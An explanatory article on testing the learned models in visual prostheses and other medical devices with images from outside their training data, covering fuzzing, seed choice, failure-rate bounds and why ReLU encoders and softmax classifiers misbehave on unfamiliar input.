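# Testing Learned Models in Medical and Assistive Devices with Images from Outside Their Training Data

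## Why a device's model is tested on images it was not trained for

Some medical and assistive devices contain a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a large number of internal values to a set of examples. An engineer chooses the examples and the fitting procedure but does not write the resulting rules. Often a clinician reads the model's output and decides how to act on it. In a visual prosthesis, sometimes called a bionic eye, the model may convert camera images into electrical pulses that electrodes deliver to the retina or the brain without anyone reviewing them first.

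Developers usually check a learned model on examples that they kept out of training. But a device that someone wears all day will receive images unlike any of those examples. Testers can check how the model handles unfamiliar input by giving it images of a quite different kind, altering them thousands of times and comparing every output with fixed safety limits. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to models for retinal and cortical implants, taking half of their sets of starting images from a public collection of photographs.

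### Familiar and unfamiliar images

The training distribution is the population of inputs that a model's training examples represent. If the examples are retinal photographs from one clinic, the population is roughly every photograph that the clinic's camera would take of similar patients. Before training, developers set some examples aside as a held-out test set. The model does not learn from these, so a good score on them means that it has learned something more general than its training examples. Engineers call this generalisation, but it is limited because a held-out set normally contains in-distribution inputs, which come from the same population as the training data. In the retinal example, the patients would be new, but the camera and clinic would be the same.

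An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs systematically from the training data of the model under test, so whether an image is OOD depends on the model. A photograph of a kitchen is OOD for a network trained only on handwritten numerals, but ordinary for one trained on household scenes. OOD inputs can also occur in normal use. A device's operating domain is the set of inputs it will receive in use, which may be wider than the training distribution or simply different from it. For example, a device may be used in a kitchen every morning even if its model was not trained on images of kitchens.

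Researchers in this field often use two public image collections, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Nearly all the images show a bright stroke on a black background. ImageNet holds millions of photographs from the web, sorted into thousands of categories such as dog breeds, vehicles, tools, food and furniture. Researchers use MNIST when they want a simple task that a model can learn quickly, and ImageNet when they want images more like what people see in everyday life.

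An image can differ from the training data in its statistics, its content, or both. Image statistics are properties of the pixel values, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness, noise and the share of the frame that is dark. Content is what the picture shows. Dimming a handwritten 7 and adding some sensor noise changes the statistics but not the content. If the 7 is replaced with a letter K from the same pen on the same black background, the content changes and the statistics barely do. An ImageNet photograph given to a network trained on digits differs in both, since it has mid-greys from edge to edge, no single stroke and no black surround. If the network fails on the photograph, the failure alone does not show which difference caused it.

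### From camera to phosphene

Visual prostheses stimulate surviving cells in the visual pathway of people who have gone blind. *Hybrid Neural Autoencoders for Stimulus Encoding in Visual and Other Sensory Neuroprostheses* (Granley, Relic and Beyeler, 2022) describes the signal path of a retinal device. A camera records the scene and passes each image to a vision processing unit. A stimulus encoder in that unit converts the image into pulse settings for each electrode: the strength of the current (amplitude), the length of each pulse (duration) and the number of pulses per second (frequency). The electrodes deliver the pulses, and the user perceives phosphenes, which are localised spots or flashes of light. *A novel simulation paradigm utilising MRI-derived phosphene maps for cortical prosthetic vision* reports that current cortical implants can produce fewer than 100 phosphenes. The vision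 they provide is therefore far from ordinary sight.

Conventional encoders treat each electrode as a pixel and set its current by the brightness of the matching spot in the image, which works badly. In the retina, current spreads along bundles of nerve fibres, so a phosphene may look like a streak or a wedge, and two electrodes over the same bundle may fail to produce two separate spots. Phosphenes also vary a great deal between patients. In the visual cortex they tend to be round but grow larger towards the edge of the visual field, as *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* (van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues, 2024) explains.

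A learned encoder can compensate for some of this. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*, Granley, Fauvel and colleagues (2023) built one for a simulated retinal implant with a 15 × 15 grid of electrodes. It takes a 49 × 49 pixel image and 13 parameters that describe the patient, and returns three settings for each electrode. They tested it by giving the simulated percepts to a separate network that recognises digits. That network identified 51% of the digits from the brightness-copying method, and it identified 95.6% of those from the learned encoder when the encoder had the patient's true parameters.

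### Training against a simulated patient

Nobody has a large set of images paired with the ideal pulses for each, and a patient can typically give only indirect feedback, such as a verbal description of a phosphene. Developers therefore train the encoder against a simulation. They first write a forward model, a program that predicts what a patient would see for any given set of pulses, using data from earlier implant users. Then they hold the forward model fixed and train the encoder to invert it. A target image *t* goes into the encoder, the encoder outputs pulses, the forward model turns the pulses into a predicted percept, and a distance function *d* compares the percept with the target. In symbols, training looks for the encoder weights *w* that minimise the average of

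*d*( *t*, *f*( *E*<sub>*w*</sub>(*t*, *φ*), *φ* ) )

where *E*<sub>*w*</sub> is the encoder, *f* is the forward model and *φ* stands for the patient's parameters, such as the position and rotation of the implant. The training program picks new values of *φ* at random so that one encoder can serve many patients. The forward model has to be differentiable, which means that the program can calculate how a small change in any pulse setting would change the percept, and so in which direction to nudge each weight. Van der Grinten and colleagues built their cortical simulator to have this property.

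Only the images that developers feed through this loop shape the encoder. Granley, Fauvel and colleagues used MNIST digits, a common choice. In their 2022 study, Granley, Relic and Beyeler also trained encoders on about 47,000 pictures of people and household objects, cut out from their backgrounds, and *End-to-end optimization of prosthetic vision* used a collection of natural scenes called ADE20k. An ImageNet photograph differs much less from what these encoders were trained on.

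The distance function in the 2023 encoder combines the pixel-by-pixel difference between target and percept with a difference in higher-level visual features. It has no term for charge or current, so a dangerous pulse gets a good score if it yields a good simulated picture. The encoder's output layer excludes negative values but sets no upper limit. The outputs may well stay moderate on the training digits, because moderate outputs happen to reproduce digits, but neither the training procedure nor the network's architecture guarantees moderate outputs for a photograph. Both studies also acknowledge that where the forward model is inaccurate, training can settle on pulses that depend on the inaccuracy and would not work in a real patient.

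### Why a bad output matters

*MindSight* (Zou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a learned cortical encoder in macaques, lists the risks that earlier research has linked to excessive brain stimulation: neuron death, tissue damage, electrode failure and seizures. Its design includes a second network that blocks stimulation unless the image contains key information. But in the monkeys, stimulating fewer than 16 channels per electrode array evoked no effective percept, and the researchers added a penalty to the training objective to keep enough channels active. An encoder must avoid both extremes, which is part of the reason developers cannot simply reduce stimulation.

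The 2023 retinal encoder produces each stimulus in less than 5 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to review it before it is delivered. According to UC Santa Barbara's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant*, most visual implants run open-loop, sending predetermined patterns without measuring how the brain responds. These implants therefore have no signal that would reveal a harmful stimulus after it was delivered.

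Clinical devices normally have one more barrier, which is firmware (built-in control software) that clips, rescales or drops any stimulus outside the approved limits. Granley, Fauvel and colleagues conceded that a deep encoder might produce unconventional stimuli with adverse effects, but relied on the firmware as a safeguard. Downing and colleagues accept that the firmware prevents immediate harm but object that it hides whether the encoder itself behaved safely. Clipping also changes the pattern that the encoder computed, so the user may see something other than the intended image, and the developer may never find out.

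Researchers have only begun to use learned encoders in people. *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* describes a network that generates stimulation in real time from recordings of a human visual cortex. Herrick (2026), in *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain*, reports that the electrodes were temporary implants in one blind participant. Most of the evidence about encoder safety therefore comes from simulation. Developers can also still change an encoder easily at the simulation stage.

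### The vocabulary of fuzzing

Fuzzing is automated testing that gives a program large numbers of altered inputs and records the failures. Software engineers developed it to find crashes, and Downing and colleagues applied it to stimulus encoders.

A seed is an initial test input, such as a photograph, from which the fuzzer makes further tests. A mutation is a random alteration of a seed, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added noise. Coverage is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a model's possible behaviour a set of tests has exercised. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the fuzzer keeps a mutated image for further mutation only if it raises coverage, which steers the search towards behaviour that earlier tests have not exercised.

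A test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output is a failure. For a network that names objects in pictures, the oracle must contain the right name for each picture. A stimulus encoder can be tested with arithmetic, by adding up the currents on all the electrodes and comparing the total with the limit. An output that breaks at least one stated limit is a violation. This check does not require knowing the correct pulse pattern for an image, so unfamiliar images need no labels and are easy to use as tests.

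### What a held-out score covers

A held-out score estimates average performance over a population of images, and the estimate is sound only if the test images come from that population. The learned retinal encoder scored well on the MNIST test digits, so its developers can infer that it will do about as well on other digits of the same style, size and background. But someone with an implant will point the camera at doorways, faces, kerbs and windows with the sun behind them, and the digit score is hardly evidence of whether pulses will stay within limits on those scenes.

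A held-out set recorded from what users actually see, where one exists, is the right basis for estimating how often a device fails in ordinary use, and OOD tests do not replace it. But an implant still in development has few users or none, so there may be nothing to record. Any recording also covers only the homes, streets and weather that happened to be in it. Photographs from an unrelated collection are a rough substitute, but they at least test the model on a different kind of image from the one on which the developer already has good results.

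A model's failure on a strange image may have little bearing on patients if no camera on a user's head would ever produce that image. A valid input is one that the device could encounter in use and is expected to handle. An OOD test is informative about patient safety to the extent that its images are valid inputs or close to them.

### Equal scores, different models

Even a developer who cares only about familiar inputs has a reason to test on unfamiliar ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a pipeline (the full procedure for training and validating a model) underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. They showed that these models can behave very differently in deployment, although developers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

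In MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the corner pixels are almost always black, which is stored as zero. A network multiplies each pixel value by weights, so a zero pixel adds nothing to the output, and training leaves the weights for the corner pixels close to their random starting values. Two networks trained from different random starting values can therefore agree on every digit in the test set. But when both are shown a photograph with bright sky in the corners, those leftover random weights affect the output, and they do so differently in each network.

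The effect has been observed in models for medical images. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to grade eye disease from retinal photographs, using the same data and procedure and changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. The ten models performed almost identically on the ordinary test set, but their performance diverged on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. A second experiment compared how models that classify skin conditions performed across skin types, and again found differences between models that the overall score did not show.

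The same work sorts such checks, which it calls stress tests, by their design. A tester can split an existing test set into groups, such as skin types, and score each group separately, or replace the test set with one from a different population. Public examples of replacement sets are ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur and similar damage to ImageNet photographs and so mainly changes their statistics, and ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and in odd places. The tester can also alter single inputs and check how the output changes, which is close to what a fuzzer does with its mutations.

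These experiments tested models that classify images, not models that set currents, and passing a test on one kind of shift does not mean a model will pass on another. Still, the mechanism does not depend on what the output means, so there is no obvious reason why it would not affect stimulus encoders too. If two training runs with equal scores can differ on unfamiliar input, a safety result applies only to the weights that were tested. A retrained encoder therefore needs its own test, even when the data, code and score have not changed.

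### What 10,000 clean tests leave open

A finite test can miss rare failures even when its images are perfectly representative. Suppose each image independently has the same small probability *p* of causing a failure. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* images is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *n* = 10,000, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. A test of 10,000 images with no failures therefore excludes, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the test would still show no failures 37% of the time.

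Downing and colleagues tested a retinal encoder on 10,000 ordinary images, and none led to a physically impossible pulse, one too long to fit into its own cycle. But fuzzing showed that the encoder could produce such pulses.

Three in 10,000 sounds reassuring until one counts frames. Take a device that processes 20 frames a second, a modest assumption for an encoder that needs under 5 milliseconds per stimulus. It gets through 72,000 frames in an hour. At the highest rate that the clean test allows, about 22 of them would contain a failure, or one every two and three-quarter minutes. This is a ceiling and not an estimate, and the true number may be zero. The test simply cannot tell the two apart. The ceiling comes down in proportion to the number of clean images:

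| Independent images, no failures | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failing frames per hour at 20 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3 in 1,000 | up to about 215 |
| 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 | up to about 22 |
| 100,000 | about 3 in 100,000 | up to about 2 |
| 1,000,000 | about 3 in 1,000,000 | up to about 0.2 |

To bring the ceiling down to a single failing frame in a twelve-hour day, a tester would need around 2.6 million clean, independent images.

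The weakest assumption here is that the images are independent, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. At 20 frames a second, 10,000 frames are a little over eight minutes of footage, perhaps of one street, and are worth far fewer than 10,000 separate tests. The same dependence makes failures cluster when the device is in use. The long-run average per hour stays the same, but someone who looks for three seconds at a scene the encoder handles badly could receive sixty bad frames in a row, and then none for the rest of the day. Whether tissue tolerates a burst less well than the same number of scattered pulses is a clinical question that an hourly average can't answer.

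The upper bound on the failure rate also applies only to the population the test images came from. Testing a model on ten thousand clean images of digits, for example, puts no upper bound on how often it fails on images of living rooms.

Fuzzing can produce a counterexample, which is a specific image on which the encoder breaks a specific limit and which a developer can run again. One such image refutes the claim that the encoder never breaks that limit, however many tests it passed before. Fuzzing does not give a better estimate of *p*. A fuzzer selects and alters images to reach new behaviour, so the share of its tests that fail is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

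## How learned models respond to unfamiliar images

A stimulus encoder performs the same arithmetic on every image. It multiplies pixel values by weights, adds the products and passes the sums to the next layer, without checking whether the image resembles the training data. The output for an unfamiliar image therefore depends on how this arithmetic behaves at values that training never covered. Engineers can work out much of this behavior from the network's design before running any tests.

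### Straight lines beyond the data

An encoder is a regression model, so it returns a quantity, such as a current in microamps, whereas a classifier returns a category. Regression easily goes wrong when someone extends a fitted line past its data. Children grow about 6 cm a year between the ages of five and ten, and a straight line describes their heights well. Extended to age 40, the same line predicts adults more than three metres tall. The children's measurements don't show this error because it lies entirely outside their age range.

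Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) also extrapolate in straight lines. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, *z*, and returns

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A rectified linear unit outputs zero if the weighted sum of its inputs is negative and the sum itself if it is positive. If the sums ran from −5 to 3 during training and a new image produces a sum of 30, the unit outputs 30. Later layers might dampen that value if the unit is in a hidden layer, but a unit in the output layer sends it straight to the electrode, as an amplitude ten times the highest in training.

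Granley and colleagues used ReLUs in the output layers of their retinal encoder, so its output has no upper limit. Everywhere else they used leaky ReLUs, which return a small fraction of a negative input where a ReLU would return zero. The network has 45 million parameters and is built from blocks of three fully connected layers. Each unit in these layers receives every value from the layer before, so a unit in the first image layer has a separate weight for each of the 2,401 pixels in a 49 × 49 image.

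All these operations are either linear or made of two straight pieces, so the whole network is piecewise linear. For a given patient, the space of possible images divides into a vast number of regions, and within each region every output is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Training adjusts these sums to fit the regions that contain digits. A photograph may fall in a region that contains no digits, where the weighted sum is a by-product of fitting the network elsewhere.

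The blocks also contain batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network on a standard scale during training by subtracting the average of the current batch of examples and dividing by their standard deviation. After training, a network normally uses a fixed average and standard deviation taken from the training images, so values from an unfamiliar image may not be brought back to that scale. For example, if a unit's sums on digits averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a photograph that produces a sum of 25 comes out at 20, which is far outside the range the next layer usually receives.

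The encoder predicts the amplitudes first and feeds them into a last block, which predicts frequency and pulse duration. An abnormally high amplitude is therefore an unfamiliar input to that block and can cause further errors. Errors in the three settings also compound. The charge in a pulse is its amplitude times its duration, so an image that doubled both would quadruple the charge. If duration and frequency both rise far enough, the pulse becomes too long to fit in its cycle.

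Unfamiliar images can also lower the sums. If a sum is negative, the ReLU output is zero, so the electrode delivers no stimulation and the user sees nothing at that spot. The limits that Downing and colleagues check are all maximums, so an encoder that produces no stimulation in front of a staircase would pass them all.

### What the encoders learned from

The original retinal encoder learned only from MNIST digits, which Granley and colleagues scaled to a maximum brightness of 2. In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) explain that a brightness of 1 is barely visible in the simulated percepts and 2 is ideal. A value of 5 is too bright, and at 10 white fills most of the view. The training objective also used VGG19, a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs, but only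 to compare digits with simulated percepts of digits, so the encoder itself never trained on photographs.

Downing and colleagues also tested a later version of this encoder. They describe it as having "larger training data" and a link between pulse duration and amplitude, but do not name the data. They trace the encoder to work by Schoinas and colleagues, who used the same type of encoder with MNIST digits as targets and mention no larger image collection. The larger training data might include more digits, other pictures or a wider range of simulated patients. Downing and colleagues treat ImageNet photographs as out-of-distribution for all their models, which is certainly right for the original encoder and probably right for the later one.

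The encoder's 13 patient parameters can also fall outside the training range. Schoinas and colleagues tested this with 17 sighted students, who looked at pairs of simulated percepts on a monitor and picked the one that better matched a named digit. The researchers used these choices to tune the learned encoder's patient parameters. When the simulated patient was inside the training range, the students' average preference for the tuned encoder over simple brightness-copying corresponded to odds of about 800 to 1. Outside the range, the odds fell to about 7 to 1. The percepts were distorted with every method, including brightness-copying, which involves no learning, so some of the drop may come from simulated patients whose phosphenes are harder to work with rather than from extrapolation.

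In another condition, the researchers introduced errors of up to 300% in the assumed threshold currents. Without tuning, the percepts produced with the learned encoder varied widely and were sometimes overexposed. Evidently, a familiar digit can produce an excessive response if the information about the patient is wrong.

Van der Grinten and colleagues trained several cortical encoders, including one on short videos of moving digits, one on the ADE20K collection of natural scenes, and three on white characters against a black background. Those three were for a small implant with 60 electrodes. One was a plain version, one had a penalty for activating neighbouring electrodes together, and one allowed for current leaking between electrodes. The cortical encoders that Downing and colleagues tested have the same 60 electrodes and the same three variants, so they appear to be the ones trained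 on characters. If so, photographs are about as far from their training data as from the retinal encoder's, even though van der Grinten and colleagues trained another encoder on natural scenes.

The cortical encoders are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. A filter that learned to detect strokes in the middle therefore also works in the corners, which avoids the near-random corner weights of a fully connected network. But a filter that responds to bright edges will respond all over a photograph of a bookshelf. Even if each response is moderate, the encoder may activate far more electrodes than it would for a single letter.

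### From brightness to current

A short calculation shows how an encoder could handle digits safely and fail on an ordinary photograph. The numbers are an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that the total current rises in strict proportion to the mean brightness of the image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The mean for MNIST is about 0.13, because most of each image is black. For ImageNet, programmers commonly use channel means of 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, which average about 0.45. If a typical digit drew 2 mA, a typical photograph would draw

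2 mA × 0.45 / 0.13 ≈ 6.9 mA

An average photograph exceeds the 6 mA limit on total current that Downing and colleagues set for the retinal implant. In this example, an image reaches the limit at a mean brightness of 0.39. An image of a digit would need three times its usual amount of white to reach it. A photograph of a snowy street with a mean brightness of 0.8 would draw over 12 mA, while one of the same street at night, with a mean of 0.1, would draw 1.5 mA.

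The result also depends on how the tester scales the photographs. Scaling the digits to a maximum of 2, as Granley and colleagues did, doubles their mean to 0.26. Scaling the photographs in the same way keeps the ratio the same, but leaving them on the scale from 0 to 1 lowers the predicted current to about 3.5 mA, well within the limit. A test report that omits the scaling is hard to interpret.

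In a real network, current is not strictly proportional to image brightness. The constants in each layer can produce some current even for a black image. Some weights are negative, so extra light in certain places lowers the current, and two photographs with the same mean brightness can produce quite different currents. Phosphenes also overlap, and the retinal simulation adds up the percepts from all electrodes, so a large bright area needs less current per electrode than an isolated spot does. An encoder could learn to use less current for such areas, but training images made of thin strokes contain few examples of them.

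The ReLU outputs also introduce an upward bias, so even errors with no particular direction tend to increase the total current when many electrodes are near their cutoff. For example, if the sums for all 225 electrodes of the retinal implant are exactly zero, an unfamiliar image might raise half of them by 10 µA and lower the rest by 10 µA. These changes would cancel, but the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the total rises by about 1.1 mA.

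Even an encoder that generalises well can produce excessive currents, because a bright photograph fills the whole visual field and reproducing it faithfully requires driving electrodes everywhere. Van der Grinten and colleagues observed this on familiar images. When they trained an encoder on ADE20K scenes without bounding its outputs, it learned to represent bright areas with amplitudes above 2,000 µA, which they considered unusable in practice. Adding photographs to the training set may therefore make an encoder's response to photographs more accurate but still leave it unsafe, unless the objective penalises high currents or the output layer rules them out.

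### Outputs with a ceiling

One way to rule them out is to replace the ReLU in the output layer with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1:

σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Multiplying the result by a maximum amplitude gives an output that cannot exceed that maximum. With a maximum of 100 µA, a sum of 0 gives 50 µA, a sum of 5 gives 99.3 µA, and a sum of 50 gives almost exactly 100 µA. If an extreme image raises the sum above 5, the output therefore increases by less than 1 µA, however large the sum becomes.

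In a second training run on the ADE20K scenes, Van der Grinten and colleagues instead limited the encoder to ten fixed amplitudes between 0 and 128 µA. A function with fixed steps is flat almost everywhere, which gives the training program no slope to follow, so they updated the weights using the slope of a smoothed version of the steps. The phosphenes were smaller and dimmer than in the unbounded run, but a second network could still reconstruct the original scenes accurately from them. The researchers also changed the weighting of the different parts of the training objective, so the two runs differ in more than the amplitude limits. They did not test whether people could interpret the phosphenes.

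A ceiling on each electrode's current does not guarantee a safe total. Downing and colleagues allow a total of 3.6 mA for the cortical implant, but 60 electrodes at the full amplitude of 128 µA would deliver 7.68 mA, and 29 are enough to exceed the limit. To guarantee a safe total through individual ceilings alone, a developer would have to hold every electrode to 60 µA, even when only three or four are active. The ceiling must also be no higher than the limit for a single electrode, and the cortical encoders slightly exceed that limit for charge.

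Bounded outputs can also make a problem harder to see. An encoder whose sums before bounding are 5 for one image and 50 for another delivers nearly the same stimulus for both, although the second image is much further outside the normal operating range. If a bright scene pushes every electrode to its maximum, the user sees only a featureless glow, even though each electrode is within its limit.

With an encoder that has ReLU outputs, the current is also bounded in use, because pixel values have a maximum. Calculating the highest possible current exactly is extremely hard for a network with 45 million parameters. Fuzzing can establish only that it is at least as high as the largest value found.

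### Why classifiers can be confident about anything

Many medical models are classifiers, for instance networks that grade eye disease from retinal photographs. Their outputs cannot run away in the same sense, because they are probabilities. The network first computes a score *z*<sub>*k*</sub> for each class *k*, and a function called softmax converts the scores:

*p*<sub>*k*</sub> = *e*<sup>*z*<sub>*k*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*z*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>

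The probabilities always add up to 1 over the network's classes. Unless the developer includes a class for "none of these", a network with five disease grades will divide all the probability among them, even for a photograph of a kitchen. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores, so a high probability means that one score is well above the others. This can happen even when the image doesn't look much like anything in the training data.

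In a ReLU network the lead can grow without limit. Take any image and multiply all its pixel values by a factor *α*. As *α* increases, the input moves along a straight line through the space of images. The network has a finite number of linear regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on each score has the form *αu*<sub>*k*</sub> + *b*<sub>*k*</sub>, with fixed values of *u* and *b*, and the lead of class 1 over class 2 is

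*α*(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub>) + (*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>)

Unless the two largest values of *u* are equal, the top class's lead keeps growing and its probability approaches 100%. The table shows how quickly this can happen with ten classes if the top score starts 1 ahead of the other nine, which are all equal, and the lead grows in proportion to *α*.

| Pixel values multiplied by | Lead of the top score | Probability of the top class |
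|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.96% |

Nothing about the picture has changed except its scale, and the network has gone from undecided to practically certain.

This argument applies to inputs arbitrarily far from the data, but real images are only a limited distance away. If each image is treated as a vector of pixel values, a typical photograph is only about one and a half times as long as a typical MNIST digit on the same scale, and a completely white image is about three times as long. The argument therefore proves that a ReLU classifier has no built-in tendency to become less certain away from its data, but testers still have to run any particular photograph through the classifier to find out whether it gets a confident answer.

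Classifiers often give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images. If an image contains none of the features that the network relies on, the scores may stay close together, and softmax then spreads the probability almost evenly. If the last hidden layer consists of sigmoid units, its values saturate, so the scores stop growing as inputs become more extreme. Developers can also train a classifier to give even probabilities on unrelated images, which helps with images of that sort but may not help with others. Models that base their scores on distance from the training examples can be designed to lose confidence as that distance grows. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the scores by the same constant. This makes the network less confident overall, but in a ReLU network the highest score's lead over the others still grows without limit as inputs become more extreme,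 only more slowly.

A classifier's high confidence on an out-of-distribution image can be correct. For example, a good classifier should still label a slightly dimmed image of a 7 as a 7 with high confidence.

Misplaced confidence also matters for encoders, because researchers use classifiers to evaluate them. The digit-recognising network that Granley and colleagues used would have to classify even the percept of a kitchen as a digit, and it might do so with high confidence. A developer could not tell from its score whether a user could find the sink.

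## Choosing the seed images

A fuzzer makes its tests by altering seed images, so the seeds largely determine which images it will try. If a tester rotates, blurs and stretches a handwritten 7 and adds noise, the result is usually still a bright stroke on a dark background. Multiplying the pixel values brightens the stroke but leaves the black pixels black, because their value is zero. Changes accumulate when the fuzzer mutates an already mutated image, so a long run may produce images somewhat different from its seeds, but it is very unlikely to turn a handwritten 7 into an image of a kitchen.

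The number of seeds also matters, because a small random set can easily miss rare scenes. Suppose night scenes make up 2% of a collection of photographs. The probability that *n* randomly chosen seeds include no night scene is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 94% for three seeds, 82% for ten and 13% for a hundred. The fuzzer can darken a daytime photograph, but that does not produce headlights against a black street.

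### What software testers found

Most controlled evidence on seeds comes from ordinary software, where the seed is a file that a program reads. *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing* (Rebert, Cha and colleagues, 2014) compared six methods of picking seed files and found that the choice of method could greatly increase the number of bugs detected. The method built into one established fuzzing tool sometimes did no better than picking files at random.

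In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing. Of these, 27 concentrated on improving the main loop of mutation and testing, and many did not give the details of their seeds. The researchers then ran their own experiments on five target programs, with about 30 trials of 24 hours each, according to the slides *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies*. For the video program FFmpeg, they started from an empty file, samples of existing videos and randomly generated videos. The results depended on the seed and varied even among the non-empty ones. A comparison of two fuzzers therefore means little unless both start from the same files.

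Herrera and colleagues (2021) compared ways of choosing seeds in *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing*. Testers commonly start from an empty file, a single representative file or a large collection gathered from the internet, but they had not agreed on which was best. A minimised collection, which is a small subset that still exercises everything the full collection does, beat all three. The researchers advise testers to document their seeds and never to evaluate a fuzzer with only one seed.

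Software testers prefer well-formed seeds because a video program rejects a malformed file in its first few checks, and the test goes no further. A stimulus encoder has no such checks, but realistic seeds still matter because a failure on a realistic image could happen to a patient.

The argument against redundant seeds does seem to apply here. A thousand similar photographs of dogs on lawns would split the testing time among near-duplicates. A tester could minimise such a collection by running each photograph through the encoder once, recording the range each electrode's current falls into, and keeping the photograph only if it reaches a range that no earlier one reached.

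### Seeds for neural networks

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, reports that testers usually sample seeds from an existing collection of inputs, and that recent projects commonly reuse a test set they have already reduced. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) repeats the view from earlier work that seed quality greatly affects fuzzing, and adds that random sampling rarely yields effective seeds.

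In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) fuzzed image classifiers on four public datasets, using as seeds every test image that the classifier had labelled correctly. They measured the share of seeds that led to at least one misclassified mutant. The average was 6.99% with the selection rule of TensorFuzz, an early fuzzer for neural networks, and 64.61% with the rule from *DeepHunter* (2018), which favours seeds that the fuzzer has picked less often. It was 77.58% with a new rule that caps how often the fuzzer may return to the same original seed.

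A tester can supply thousands of varied seeds and still get failures from only a few of them. However, the share of seeds used can be low partly because a seed counts as unused if the fuzzer mutated it many times without causing an error, even though that suggests the model handles it well. A short run also limits the share. The test on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, had 24,166 seeds and 15,000 iterations. If each iteration starts from one seed, no rule for choosing seeds could have used more than about 62% of them. The two better rules both reached about 48%. The researchers suggest that many SVHN seeds failed to trigger new coverage, but the short run may be part of the explanation.

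Vekariya and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on the failures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, retraining raised accuracy on unseen fuzzed images by 84 percentage points with the capped rule, about 77 with DeepHunter's and about 24 with TensorFuzz's. Retraining with TensorFuzz's rule also lowered accuracy on the original test images by 43 points. Its use of few seeds is a plausible cause of these weaker results, but TensorFuzz also prefers recently mutated images, which may be more heavily altered, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of seeds. On SVHN, DeepHunter's rule did slightly better than the capped one.

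Another approach is to pick inputs that look likely to fail. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, ranked test inputs for classifiers by two scores. Ambiguity is high when an input lies about equally close to two categories. Atypicality is high when few training examples of the predicted category lie nearby. Both scores rest on an estimate of how densely training examples surround a point *x*:

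density(*x*) = *k* / (*n* · *V*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *V* is the volume of the smallest ball around *x* that contains *k* of them. The ball is in the space of features that the network computes from its input, and its volume grows as the radius to the power of the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, doubling the distance to the *k*-th neighbour therefore lowers the density by a factor of 1,024. The researchers compared their ranking with 23 others in 18 test conditions, including damaged and deliberately misleading inputs. Their ranking came first in 14 conditions and second in the other four.

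Atypicality can be measured for an encoder because it requires only a distance to the training images. Ambiguity does not apply, since an encoder does not choose between categories. A tester could rank photographs by density, take some seeds from each part of the ranking and see how far from the training data the violations begin, which would be more informative than testing only the most extreme images. The classifier experiments offer little help in choosing between training images and photographs from outside the training data, because Vekariya and colleagues took every seed from the classifier's own test set.

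### Unfamiliar to the model, ordinary for the device

Testers need to check both whether an image resembles the training data and whether the device is likely to be used on such images, because one doesn't determine the other. An ImageNet photograph is out of distribution for an encoder trained on digits, but it is closer than any digit to what a head-mounted camera will record. For a network that detects disease in chest X-rays, the same photograph is outside both the training data and the intended use.

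| Model | Test image | Resembles the training data? | Could occur in intended use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on digits | Handwritten digit on black | Yes | Rarely |
| Encoder trained on digits | Photograph of a street | No | Yes, or something close to it |
| Encoder trained on photographs | Photograph of a street | Broadly | Yes, or something close to it |
| Encoder trained on photographs | Handwritten digit on black | No | Rarely |
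| Chest X-ray classifier | Photograph of a street | No | No |
| Chest X-ray classifier | X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner | Only partly | Yes, if the new clinic will use the device |

The street photograph is a useful safety test for the encoder in the second row because it is new to the model but ordinary for the user. For the X-ray classifier, it only tests whether the software refuses a file uploaded by mistake. An X-ray from another scanner is a far better test for that classifier, even though it looks much less unusual.

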